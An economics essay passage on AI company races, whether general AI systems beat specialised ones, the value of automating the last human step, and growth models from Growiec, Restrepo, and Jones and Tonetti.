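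At a price of $5, neither company would recover what it spent on development. Increasing returns are therefore dangerous for AI companies with close rivals, because the high development costs that would protect a monopoly would ruin competitors who fight on price. The companies can avoid this if some drop out, or if their models differ enough that customers will pay extra for a particular one.

Generality increases the number of tasks on which a system can save money, but it doesn't determine how the maker and the customer split the saving. It could reduce the maker's share, since a general model competes with other general models and with the best narrow tool for each job. Growiec writes that in a free market, all the returns from a system that can do everything would go to the shareholders of the company that introduced it, but this follows only if no competitor has anything similar.

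Suppliers take a share as well. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google also builds rival models and owns part of Anthropic, so it can make money from general AI even if its own models lose.

Estimates of what these companies are worth vary widely, partly because people disagree about who will keep the value. Before its listing, Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion.

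### Why companies keep racing

Companies might keep spending even if they expect the average competitor to lose money, because they could lose more by staying out. In an invented example, four companies can each spend $200 billion for an equal chance at a prize worth $600 billion. Each also has an existing business, such as a search engine, and will lose $100 billion of it if it stays out while another company competes.

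| Number of rivals racing | Expected result if the company races | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$400 billion | $0 |
| 1 | +$100 billion | −$100 billion |
| 2 | $0 | −$100 billion |
| 3 | −$50 billion | −$100 billion |

In this example, all four companies race because each does better by racing, whatever the others do, and not because any of them is overconfident or badly informed. Each expects to lose $50 billion as a result. They would all be better off if nobody raced, but then any one of them could gain $400 billion by starting.

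Overconfidence would make the race worse. If each of the four companies thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, each expects a profit of $40 billion, although the chances add up to 160%. Wachter and Wachter discuss this possibility, citing 1980 work by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on winner-take-all research races. The five firms are building for overlapping markets, and the shares they expect may add up to more than the whole market. As a check, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each firm separately, as if it would be the only survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify the spending ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. So each firm would still need large gains from AI even if it expected to be the only survivor, which at most one of them can be.

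This also weakens the paper's main inference. If companies spend partly to avoid falling behind, their spending overstates how much they expect AI to earn. Spending could instead understate expected earnings if a few firms are holding back investment to keep prices high, as the paper also notes, but that is hard to reconcile with spending that has doubled in a year.

Long-term contracts for computing make it harder to stop building models. A company that has to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it will compare the value of another model with only the remaining cost of building one, which may be quite small. Companies are also competing for control as well as money, and Growiec thinks they may keep racing even if they believe the result will probably be hostile to people, because they fear a competitor will overtake them.

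Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this. According to thezvi, the company says that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI, and that it is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

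## Do general systems beat specialised ones?

A company that joins this race still has to choose between one general system and many narrow tools. The choice depends on running costs as well as development costs, because a general system may cost more each time somebody uses it.

In an invented example, one general system costs $5 billion to build. A thousand narrow tools that do the same work equally well cost $10 million each, or $10 billion in all. The general system starts $5 billion ahead. But it is bigger than any of the tools and does more calculation for each answer, so each use costs 0.8 cents more. The saving runs out after

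$$\frac{10\text{ billion} - 5\text{ billion}}{0.008} = 625\text{ billion uses}$$

If a billion people used the system twice a day, that would take about ten months, after which the narrow tools would have been cheaper.

Economists speak of *economies of scope* when one producer can make several things together for less than separate producers could. For AI, these economies depend partly on how much training the tasks have in common. Nearly all office work needs a grasp of language, for instance, and the developer of a general system pays for that training only once. They also depend on whether skills carry over between tasks. If they do, as when practice at programming makes a model better with spreadsheets, each new task costs little to add, but otherwise the developer still has to pay to train the model for each one. Any savings have to be weighed against a general system's extra cost per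 use.

A developer can choose separately for each of the thousand tasks. Once the general system exists, a narrow tool for one task is worth building if people will use it often enough to recover its cost at 0.8 cents per use.

| Cost of the narrow tool | Uses needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| $10 million, built from scratch | 1.25 billion |
| $1 million, adapted from an existing model | 125 million |
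| $100,000, adapted very cheaply | 12.5 million |

A general system suits the many tasks that come up only occasionally, leaving narrow tools for the few that people repeat constantly, such as filtering spam.

The 0.8 cents is invented but realistic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company charges $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that its most capable public model writes, so 0.8 cents buys 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. That is a lot for sorting one email but almost nothing for a floor plan. The general system's disadvantage also disappears if its mistakes cost users a cent less each time.

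### The case for specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Because no single job needs every ability an AI could have, he proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of task-focused systems, some of which build new ones.

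Drexler pictured each service as a tile covering part of a space of possible tasks. Broad services are large tiles, and similar services lie close together. Software would represent each task and service as a long list of numbers, and would be trained to place tasks near the services that do them well. It would then pick the service nearest to the task. Online shops already used this method to recommend products from catalogues of billions of items. If a task fell in a gap between tiles, a development service would build a new service for it. The first use would be slow and expensive, but later uses would be cheap.

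With this design, people no longer have to choose which tool to use. The design also has safety advantages, because engineers can test each component separately, reuse the reliable ones, and have independent systems check each other's work.

Some of Drexler's reasoning has dated badly. In 2019 a network that recognised faces could not translate text, and he wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. That is much easier to imagine now that a single large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. However, Drexler was mainly arguing against the idea of a single self-directed agent that improves itself. He expected a full set of AI services to be as general as AGI, so he disagrees with believers in AGI largely about how to organise general ability.

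A more recent argument for specialisation is that much of the work inside AI agents is routine. An agent that processes invoices might call a model dozens of times per invoice, mostly for small steps such as finding the date. A small model can handle those steps, especially after *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on examples of the task, and the agent can save the expensive model for the occasional invoice that makes no sense. But a small model can still be general. For most everyday coding and office work, Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2, and Opus is also a general model.

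Some jobs also need data that general models mostly lack. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, can learn from everything its cars record. Driving also requires fast reactions. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release of Claude Fable 5, lists a wait of 108 seconds before the first token of an answer. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. General models can answer much faster if they reason less, but a taxi always needs a decision within a fraction of a second.

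Less famous businesses have unusual data too. In *Building the case for specialized AI*, McMillan describes a vision system that monitors the size of rocks on a quarry's conveyor belts. It revealed hidden downtime of 5 to 10% of operating hours. He argues that the leading AI companies have little reason to train for such work, because few customers want it and little data about it exists. He adds that a general model gives a business no advantage if its competitors can rent the same one. McMillan's company sells specialised AI, and he gives no figures for how a general model would perform on the same task. Still, his explanation of why nobody has trained one for it is plausible.

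### The case for general systems

The simplest argument for general systems is that the same few models keep ranking first in very different fields. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 that the model was state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tested, in areas including software engineering, vision and scientific research.

Its successor, Fable 5.2, continued the pattern in November. Anthropic gives results for 14 tests, and Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards, scored highest on 12 of them. Of the other two, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better on business workflows, and the results on knowledge work were split. Anthropic chose the tests, and on three of the 12 it compares only its own models, but the range of tests is still impressive.

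| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Robotics in simulation (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% |

Improvement in so many fields at once could mean that skills carry over between tasks, or that Anthropic trained hard for each field separately. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for development costs, because developers can add tasks cheaply only if skills carry over.

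People who expect general models to keep winning often cite "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that, over several decades, general learning methods with enough computation have beaten programs that relied on experts' knowledge of a field. On this view, a company that trains a special model for law might lead for a few months, until the next general model overtakes it. Something similar happened to BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained largely on financial documents in 2023, when general models soon did better on a number of finance tests. But Sutton's argument is about learning methods, and a general method can still produce a specialised system. AlphaZero, for example, learned by a very general method but can only play board games.

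### Are tools bound to become agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen gives a different reason to doubt that limited tools will last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a "tool AI" gives information that a person then acts on, while an "agent AI" takes the action itself. Branwen argues that agents will win because they are more useful and will be more intelligent.

The argument about usefulness is that people who use a map program want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a means to that. Having a person approve each step also slows everything down. If human approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As programs improve, the person may also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the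 program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

According to the argument about intelligence, a system learns better if it can choose its data, decide how long to think and look things up. Because an agent can also decline to act, with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool where action doesn't help, and better where it does.

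Current AI only partly fits this second argument. Language models learn much of what they know passively, by predicting text that somebody else collected, and developers train them to act afterwards. Branwen accepts that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The economic argument has held up better, since AI companies now sell their best models largely as agents.

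Neither argument is directly about generality, though. A specialised agent can take over a narrow job, and most of Branwen's examples are agents with one job, such as a chess program, a trading algorithm or YouTube's recommendation system.

Demand for general systems comes from jobs that combine many kinds of task. Someone who handles complaints might read a letter, check a contract, phone a supplier and decide on a refund. Separate tools can help with each step, but whatever replaces that person has to do all of them and handle cases nobody planned for. Automating the last step that still needs a person may also be worth far more than automating any of the earlier ones.

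### What the tests compare

The best-known tests of economically useful work don't directly compare specialised AI with general AI, though such a comparison would be the best evidence. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these tests for the research institute Epoch AI. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with files that include a lot of irrelevant material. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of freelance projects.

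In February 2026 general models held the top scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the human expert on 74% of GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The three tests use different marking methods, so the gaps between these scores don't measure how much harder one kind of work is than another. But the scores do show that the best available AI for law and finance could still fail most of the tasks. Neither GDPval nor APEX-Agents was designed to test whether training on one profession would produce a better model for it.

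Security offers a closer comparison between general and specialised systems. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, whose name suggests a version adapted for security work. This is weak evidence in favour of the more general model because the two models faced different tasks. The robotics result is also limited. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%, but both are general models, and the test took place in a simulation.

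Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales show strong demand for general models, but they don't show that customers prefer these models to specialised products. For example, a company that sells software to law firms may pay OpenAI or Anthropic for the model inside it. That payment counts as a sale of a general model, even though the law firms are buying a specialised product.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these tests for judging breadth. It contains 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. On average, a project took 29 hours and cost about $630.

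Each AI agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compared each result with the professional's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that passed.

| Best agent | Results from | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
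| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 13 months, the best agent went from six acceptable projects to about 99.

Better conditions explain some of the rise. In 2025 the standard setup gave agents that operated a desktop computer up to an hour, and the average attempt by any agent cost $2.34. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The model also matters a great deal. In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

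These results are good evidence that one system can do professional work in many different fields, since it had to match specialists such as audio engineers and 3D modellers. But the index doesn't compare general AI with specialised AI, so the results are little evidence that general AI is better. An AI trained only to make 3D models might do better than Fable 5.2 on those projects, or it might fail because it couldn't understand the client's brief.

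One overall percentage can also hide large differences between fields. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. A system that averages 41.3% could be excellent in some categories and useless to customers who work in others.

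The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so the index probably understates what general models can do with text. They also left out teamwork and jobs that require contact with the client, which are a large part of most people's work. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks are self-contained, with all the necessary information supplied in advance. Even if scores were high, they would expect the jobs to remain, with workers delegating more tasks to AI and spending more time checking the results.

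More recent evidence from a real workplace supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

### General models that use narrow ones

Some of the "general" agents in the Remote Labor Index combined general and specialised models. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues gave several of them separate models for making images, speech and video, and told them to use these whenever a project needed them. The general model read the brief and planned the work, and the specialised models produced the media.

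Such an agent is limited by its parts and by how it combines them. Brand and Burnham note that agents relying on a particular video model inherited its trouble with rendering text. An agent also has to account for what each specialised tool's output is for, which GPT-5.5 failed to do in 2026. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model.

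General models can also operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so nobody has to build a special connection to each program. This method is slow, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Although that is much faster than the 75 minutes its predecessor needed for a lower score, a company that performs the same task thousands of times a day would still be better off with a dedicated program.

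Specialisation also occurs inside single models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, one component sends each piece of text to a few small networks from a large pool. These networks specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler cites a translation system that used this method to increase its capacity about a thousandfold. Only the chosen networks run, so the computation needed for each answer rises far less than the model's size. This weakens the assumption in the invented example that a general system must be much more expensive to use.

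Whether these mixtures count as general systems depends on whether the concern is economics or safety. A customer who hands over a brief and gets back finished work has bought a general-purpose system, whatever is inside it. Such a system could also replace the person who used to coordinate the tools. This is enough to support the economic argument for generality, which doesn't require a single neural network. The internal design matters more for safety. Drexler wanted components that engineers could test separately and that would check each other, and a general model directing a thousand copies of itself provides much less of that independence. Anthropic already describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

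Better general models could also lead to more narrow ones. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning work where it runs experiments, measures the results and tries to improve them. If a model like this could cut the cost of a narrow tool from $10 million to $100,000, the tool in the invented example would pay for itself after 12.5 million uses instead of 1.25 billion. Specialised systems would then be worth building for many tasks that are too rare to justify them today.

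## Why would automating the last human step be worth so much?

Suppose a job has ten steps, and each takes a person an hour or a machine a minute. A person working alone needs ten hours.

| Steps the machine does | Time per job | Speed compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 305 minutes | 2.0 |
| 8 | 128 minutes | 4.7 |
| 9 | 69 minutes | 8.7 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 60 |

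Automating any step saves 59 minutes, so someone who needs the job done only once gains no more from automating the tenth step than from automating the first.

The tenth step matters much more to someone who wants the job done repeatedly. If the machine does nine steps and a person does the tenth, the person can finish ten jobs in a ten-hour day. The machine needs only nine minutes per job, so it sits idle most of the day, and a second machine wouldn't increase output. If the machine does all ten steps, it finishes 60 jobs in the same ten hours. Two machines finish 120, and the owner can keep adding machines for as long as customers want more.

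A system general enough to handle all ten steps of a process produces this gain, but a tool that handles only nine doesn't, however fast it gets. Ten narrow tools could also produce it if they covered every step and passed work to each other without help, so this is an argument for automating every step, and one general system is one way to do that.

Even a little remaining human work limits output again. A person who spends six minutes checking each finished job can check 100 jobs in ten hours, which is less than the output of two machines.

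### When machines complement people and when they replace them

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, built this idea into a model of a whole economy. In the model, all work consists of two sub-tasks, and each is useless without the other. Either people or machines can do the first. Under *partial automation* only people can do the second, while under *full automation* machines can do it too.

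A small version with invented numbers shows what happens as machines multiply. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the amounts of the two sub-tasks that get done, and let output be

$$T = \frac{2}{1/T_1 + 1/T_2}$$

which is the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 0.5. People supply 2 units of work in total and can move between the sub-tasks. A unit of machine work does as much as a unit of human work, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

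| Machine work | Output, partial automation | People's share of income | Output, full automation | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 91% | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 99% | 101 | 1% |

Up to 2 units of machine work, it makes no difference whether machines can do the second sub-task, because they take over the first one while people move to the second. Beyond 2 units, under partial automation, everyone is already working on the second sub-task, so no more of it can get done and output can't exceed 4. Each new machine then makes human work scarcer and more valuable, so people and machines become complements. Under full automation, the extra machines also work on the second sub-task, and people and machines remain substitutes.

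In this example, a unit of human work earns 0.5 at the start. With 20 units of machine work, a unit of human work earns 1.65 under partial automation but still 0.5 under full automation. Growiec also finds that wages stay constant when people and machines are perfect substitutes within each sub-task. If they are imperfect substitutes, wages rise, but more slowly than output.

Machine owners have the opposite interest. With 20 units of machine work, they earn 0.33 in total under partial automation and 10 under full automation, about 30 times as much. Under partial automation, they earn more with fewer machines, since 2 units earn them 1 in total. When machines are plentiful, competition between their makers drives down the price of machine work, and the gain goes to the people who do the scarce part. This gives a company that sells AI a good reason to want to automate the last step.

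An economy can look partially automated for some time after full automation becomes technically possible. In Growiec's fuller version, machines are better at one sub-task than the other. When they first become able to do both, they still do only the one they are better at, while people do the other and their pay rises. Machines take on the second sub-task only once there are enough of them.

Growiec illustrates this with photography. Kodak automated gradually for decades, and at its peak it employed nearly 145,300 people. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012 for about a billion dollars. He makes the same comparison between the bookseller Borders, which automated its inventory and invoices, and Amazon, which he describes as delivering a book without any human input. That is wrong about Amazon, which automated the shop assistant's work but still employs more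 than a million people, many of them in warehouses. Instagram also kept a human step, because its users take the pictures for free. Both companies removed the last employee from only one part of a service, which is much easier than removing the last person from all of it.

### What sets the growth rate

The hardware–software framework carries the argument over to long-run growth. Output $Y$ depends on hardware $X$ and software $S$, both in the broad sense:

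$$Y = F(X, S)$$

Machines now do most physical work, so $X$ is roughly the capital stock $K$, while $S$ still consists of human cognitive work $H$ and digital software $\Psi$. The function $F$ has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

Under partial automation, human cognitive work and digital software are complements. However much digital software there is, total software can't exceed some multiple $c$ of human cognitive work, and output approaches $F(K, cH)$. Suppose $H$ grows by 2% a year. Capital can grow faster for a while, but each new machine then adds less than the one before, and investment buys less growth until capital has slowed to 2% too. In the long run

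$$g_Y = g_H = g_A + g_h + g_N$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate, $A$ is technological knowledge, $h$ is average skill and $N$ is the number of workers. Human cognitive work sets the pace.

Under full automation, digital software can replace all the thinking, and there is eventually far more of it than there is human thought. Its quantity is $A\psi\chi K$, where $\psi$ is algorithmic skill and $\chi K$ is the stock of compute. Constant returns allow $K$ to come outside the function:

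$$Y \approx F(K,\; A\psi\chi K) = K \cdot F(1,\; A\psi\chi)$$

Better algorithms raise the last factor, but only up to a ceiling $b$, because software without hardware accomplishes nothing. Output is then $bK$. If people invest a share $s$ of output and a share $\delta$ of capital wears out each year, growth is

$$g_Y = sb - \delta$$

The formula no longer includes the number of people or their skill. The economy grows by building more hardware, including the computers that run the software.

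Growiec and colleagues expect full automation to speed growth up by an order of magnitude, which would require very productive hardware. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives realistic starting values: investment of 20% of output, depreciation of 5% a year, and capital worth 2.5 years of output. Then $b$ is 0.4 and growth is 3%. For growth of 30% with the same investment rate, $b$ would have to be 1.75, so a dollar of capital would have to produce its own value in about seven months. Robots and chips might do that, but it is hard to see how an office building could. People could also invest much more than 20% of output, and they might want to if robots did the building.

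Growiec and colleagues list four futures that economists have predicted. In terms of the formulas above, each follows from a different assumption.

| Future | What it assumes | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Secular stagnation | An essential step stays human for ever, and human cognitive work stops growing | Falls to zero |
| Balanced growth with limited automation | An essential step stays human, but people's cognitive work keeps growing | As fast as human cognitive work |
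| Accelerated growth | Machines can do every essential step, with constant returns to scale | As fast as hardware and compute accumulate |
| Technological singularity | Machines can do every essential step, and more machines keep making each machine more productive | Rises without limit |

Growiec and colleagues take accelerated growth as their baseline. They rule out a singularity by assuming constant returns and no further technological revolution, though they think such revolutions are quite likely.

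In a well-known 2018 defence of balanced growth, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that the economy keeps inventing new tasks that only people can do at first. Growiec replies that this argument depends on the new tasks being hard to automate. Generality matters a lot here because a general system might be able to do a new task on the day somebody thinks of it.

### Does growth need every task?

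Restrepo, who is at Yale and advises Anthropic on economics, has since written *We Won't be Missed* (2025), about a world where AI could do everything. The paper separates two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and literature as examples, and adds that academic economics may be one too.

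He then assumes that a finite amount of compute can match any human work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It follows that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of the supplementary work.

Restrepo argues that machines would end up doing all the bottleneck work because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. AI and people might at first divide that work and gain by specialising, as countries that trade do. But the human part would fall further and further behind, and since growth needs that part too, it would soon be worth automating as well.

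If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y = a\,(Q + Q_H)$$

where $Q$ is the supply of compute, $Q_H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and $a$ is what a unit of compute produces. People now just add to the total, as if they were a small extra data centre. A worker earns the value of the compute that the work saves. If matching an hour of a lawyer's hardest work uses compute that could otherwise have produced $40 of output, the lawyer earns $40 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

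Restrepo's figures give a rough sense of how far off this is. He puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, from a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. By those estimates, the world's computers at the time matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even with the lower figure for the brain, matching eight billion people would take about 80,000 times as much compute. Growiec cites 58% annual growth in general-purpose computing capacity since the 1980s, and at that rate the increase would take roughly 25 years. The comparison is crude, because AI doesn't have to copy a brain to do a job, and many jobs may need far less compute. But it does show that we could know how to build general AI without having enough compute to run it everywhere.

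If AI also does science, growth rises further, but there is still no singularity in this model. When compute grows at rate $g_Q$, output grows at $g_Q(1 + 1/\beta)$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With $\beta$ at 2 and compute growing by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. This result depends on treating compute growth as given. If AI also sped up chip production, $g_Q$ could rise.

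Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before general AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and go back to their old wages. In a published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that this compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today work in a partly automated economy. The two-sub-task example supports their objection, since a worker there earns 0.5 with no machines and 0.5 with full automation, but 1.65 in between. The zone without AI would also need land and materials, and Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if those are scarce.

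### Weak links

Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, agrees that the last steps are worth a great deal, so he expects the large gains to come late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts that AI will keep improving fast, but he doesn't think fast progress at some tasks leads to fast growth overall.

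Jones and Tonetti work out an extreme case. Suppose AI could do some share $x$ of the economy's work, measured by what it costs now, in unlimited amounts and for free, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3.

| Share of work that becomes free and unlimited | Output, if elasticity is 0.3 | Output, if elasticity is 0.5 |
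|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (half of all paid labour) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The 2% is the share of the US economy spent on ordinary software, and the 33% is a rough estimate of the share for all cognitive work. Unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth bigger if everything else stayed the same. But free software would also help people design robots and automate other jobs, so the share wouldn't stay at 33%.

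Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They try three assumptions about the end point: machines eventually do every task, they get ever closer to that without reaching it, or they can never do about 3% of tasks. If automation continues at the pace typical of American business, growth per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at the present growth rate. The results look the same under all three assumptions for about 75 years.

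In their faster simulation, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as machines in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but growth would be very fast by then. The simulation fits the recent past poorly, because it has incomes growing by 4.2% a year at its start in 2020, about twice the real rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes.

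Both cases rest on the history of machines that took over one task at a time. A general system could automate hundreds of tasks in the same year, which would make past rates of automation a poor guide. A critic who heard Jones speak about the research makes a related complaint in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The critic says Jones's fastest scenario has growth rising to 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% themselves because they think automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI optimists don't.

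Even if the remaining human work caps output, growth can be explosive before output reaches the cap. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 95% of work free raises output 20 times. An economy that got there in 20 years would have grown by about 16% a year, with people still doing 5% of its work. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* defends the view that explosive growth doesn't require full automation, using a model in which AI can never do more than a fixed share of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same automation over 20 years would bring growth of under 7% a year. The value of the last step therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure very precisely.

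The more basic disagreement is about which tasks are essential. Growiec assumes that machines will eventually do every essential task. Restrepo assumes that machines could do any work given enough compute, and that growth doesn't need the work that isn't automated. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever do everything, but they treat *every* task as essential. Professional sport is one of their examples of work that may stay human for decades. In their model, an economy with unlimited food, medicine and energy but a fixed number of athletes would eventually grow only as fast as its athletes improved. Restrepo would probably call sport supplementary and expect growth to continue.

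Restrepo is more convincing about sport, but the point doesn't extend to everything on Jones and Tonetti's list, which also includes sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring an old building. Whether such work is a bottleneck depends on its price. If people who have plenty of everything else will pay more and more for a night nurse, nursing holds growth back in Restrepo's model too.

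Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harm, because improving one link in a chain achieves little, while breaking one can do a lot of damage. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP but still enable someone to attack the financial system.

### What could keep a person in the work

Some customers want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch for the struggle and achievement of other people, and no amount of compute can supply that. Therapy is less clear. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never got tired and could match the best therapists in the world. Many people who only want to get better wouldn't, but someone who wants another person to listen would.

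This preference could matter more as people get richer. Thompson and colleagues note that rising incomes shift spending towards health care, education and entertainment, where many customers care who provides the service. But they don't think this has to stop growth. In their view, AI only has to cover enough tasks for output to keep growing without the others.

Laws can also require a person to do a step. If a doctor has to sign every prescription and takes five minutes over each, one doctor can approve only 12 an hour, however many an AI could write. A legal requirement can disappear faster than a technical obstacle, since a legislature can repeal it in an afternoon. The law can also stay in force while the doctor signs without reading. The step then takes seconds and barely limits output, even though the doctor is still employed.

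Physical work is probably the largest obstacle now. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines whenever a job requires it, and Growiec's formula adds muscles and machines together as if they were interchangeable. Neither assumption holds yet for an electrician rewiring an old house. An AI might plan the job perfectly, but someone still has to pull the cable through the wall. If AI can do the thinking long before robots can do this kind of work, the economy could stay near the 33% row of the weak-links table for years.

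Finally, a machine may be able to do a step but cost too much to use. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already handle, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Automation may become cost-effective sooner than that, because the study predates today's general models, which can take on a new visual task without a custom-built system. Materials such as rare earths could also limit growth, since automated thinking can't make more of them.

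### Signs that the last step is going

The most direct sign that the last human step had been automated would be that human time per finished job, including checking and repairs, had fallen close to zero. AI could do well on tests long before that happened. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best agent now produces acceptable work on 41% of freelance projects, but a client doesn't know in advance which ones, so somebody has to inspect them all.

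A company's output per employee is harder to interpret, because in the ten-step job it rises tenfold even though a person still does the last step. A more revealing test is for the company to buy more computing without hiring anyone. People are no longer the bottleneck if finished work keeps growing in proportion to the computing, but they still are if it levels off while work piles up waiting for the staff.

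Pay can also indicate whether the last human step has been automated. Under partial automation, people who do the remaining steps should earn more as the machines around them improve. When a new algorithm automates the last task that a skill is useful for, Restrepo expects that skill's wage to drop suddenly, because its holders have no other task to move to. If a shortage of compute is delaying automation, their pay instead levels off at the cost of the compute that could replace them. If pay for some specialists rose sharply and then fell abruptly while output kept rising, that would be strong evidence that their last step had been automated.

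A fall in labour's share of national income is much weaker evidence. In the two-sub-task example, labour's share drops from 100% to 50% as machines take over the first sub-task, whether or not they can ever do the second.

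## Was software or hardware the constraint on growth in the computer age?

If human thinking limits output for as long as it remains necessary, the limit should be visible in the past half-century, when computers improved enormously and economic growth didn't speed up. Processing power, bandwidth and the volume of data double every two to three years, according to Growiec and colleagues, while world output doubles every 20 to 30. At the midpoints of those ranges, the computing measures would grow about 65,000-fold over 40 years, while world output would roughly triple.

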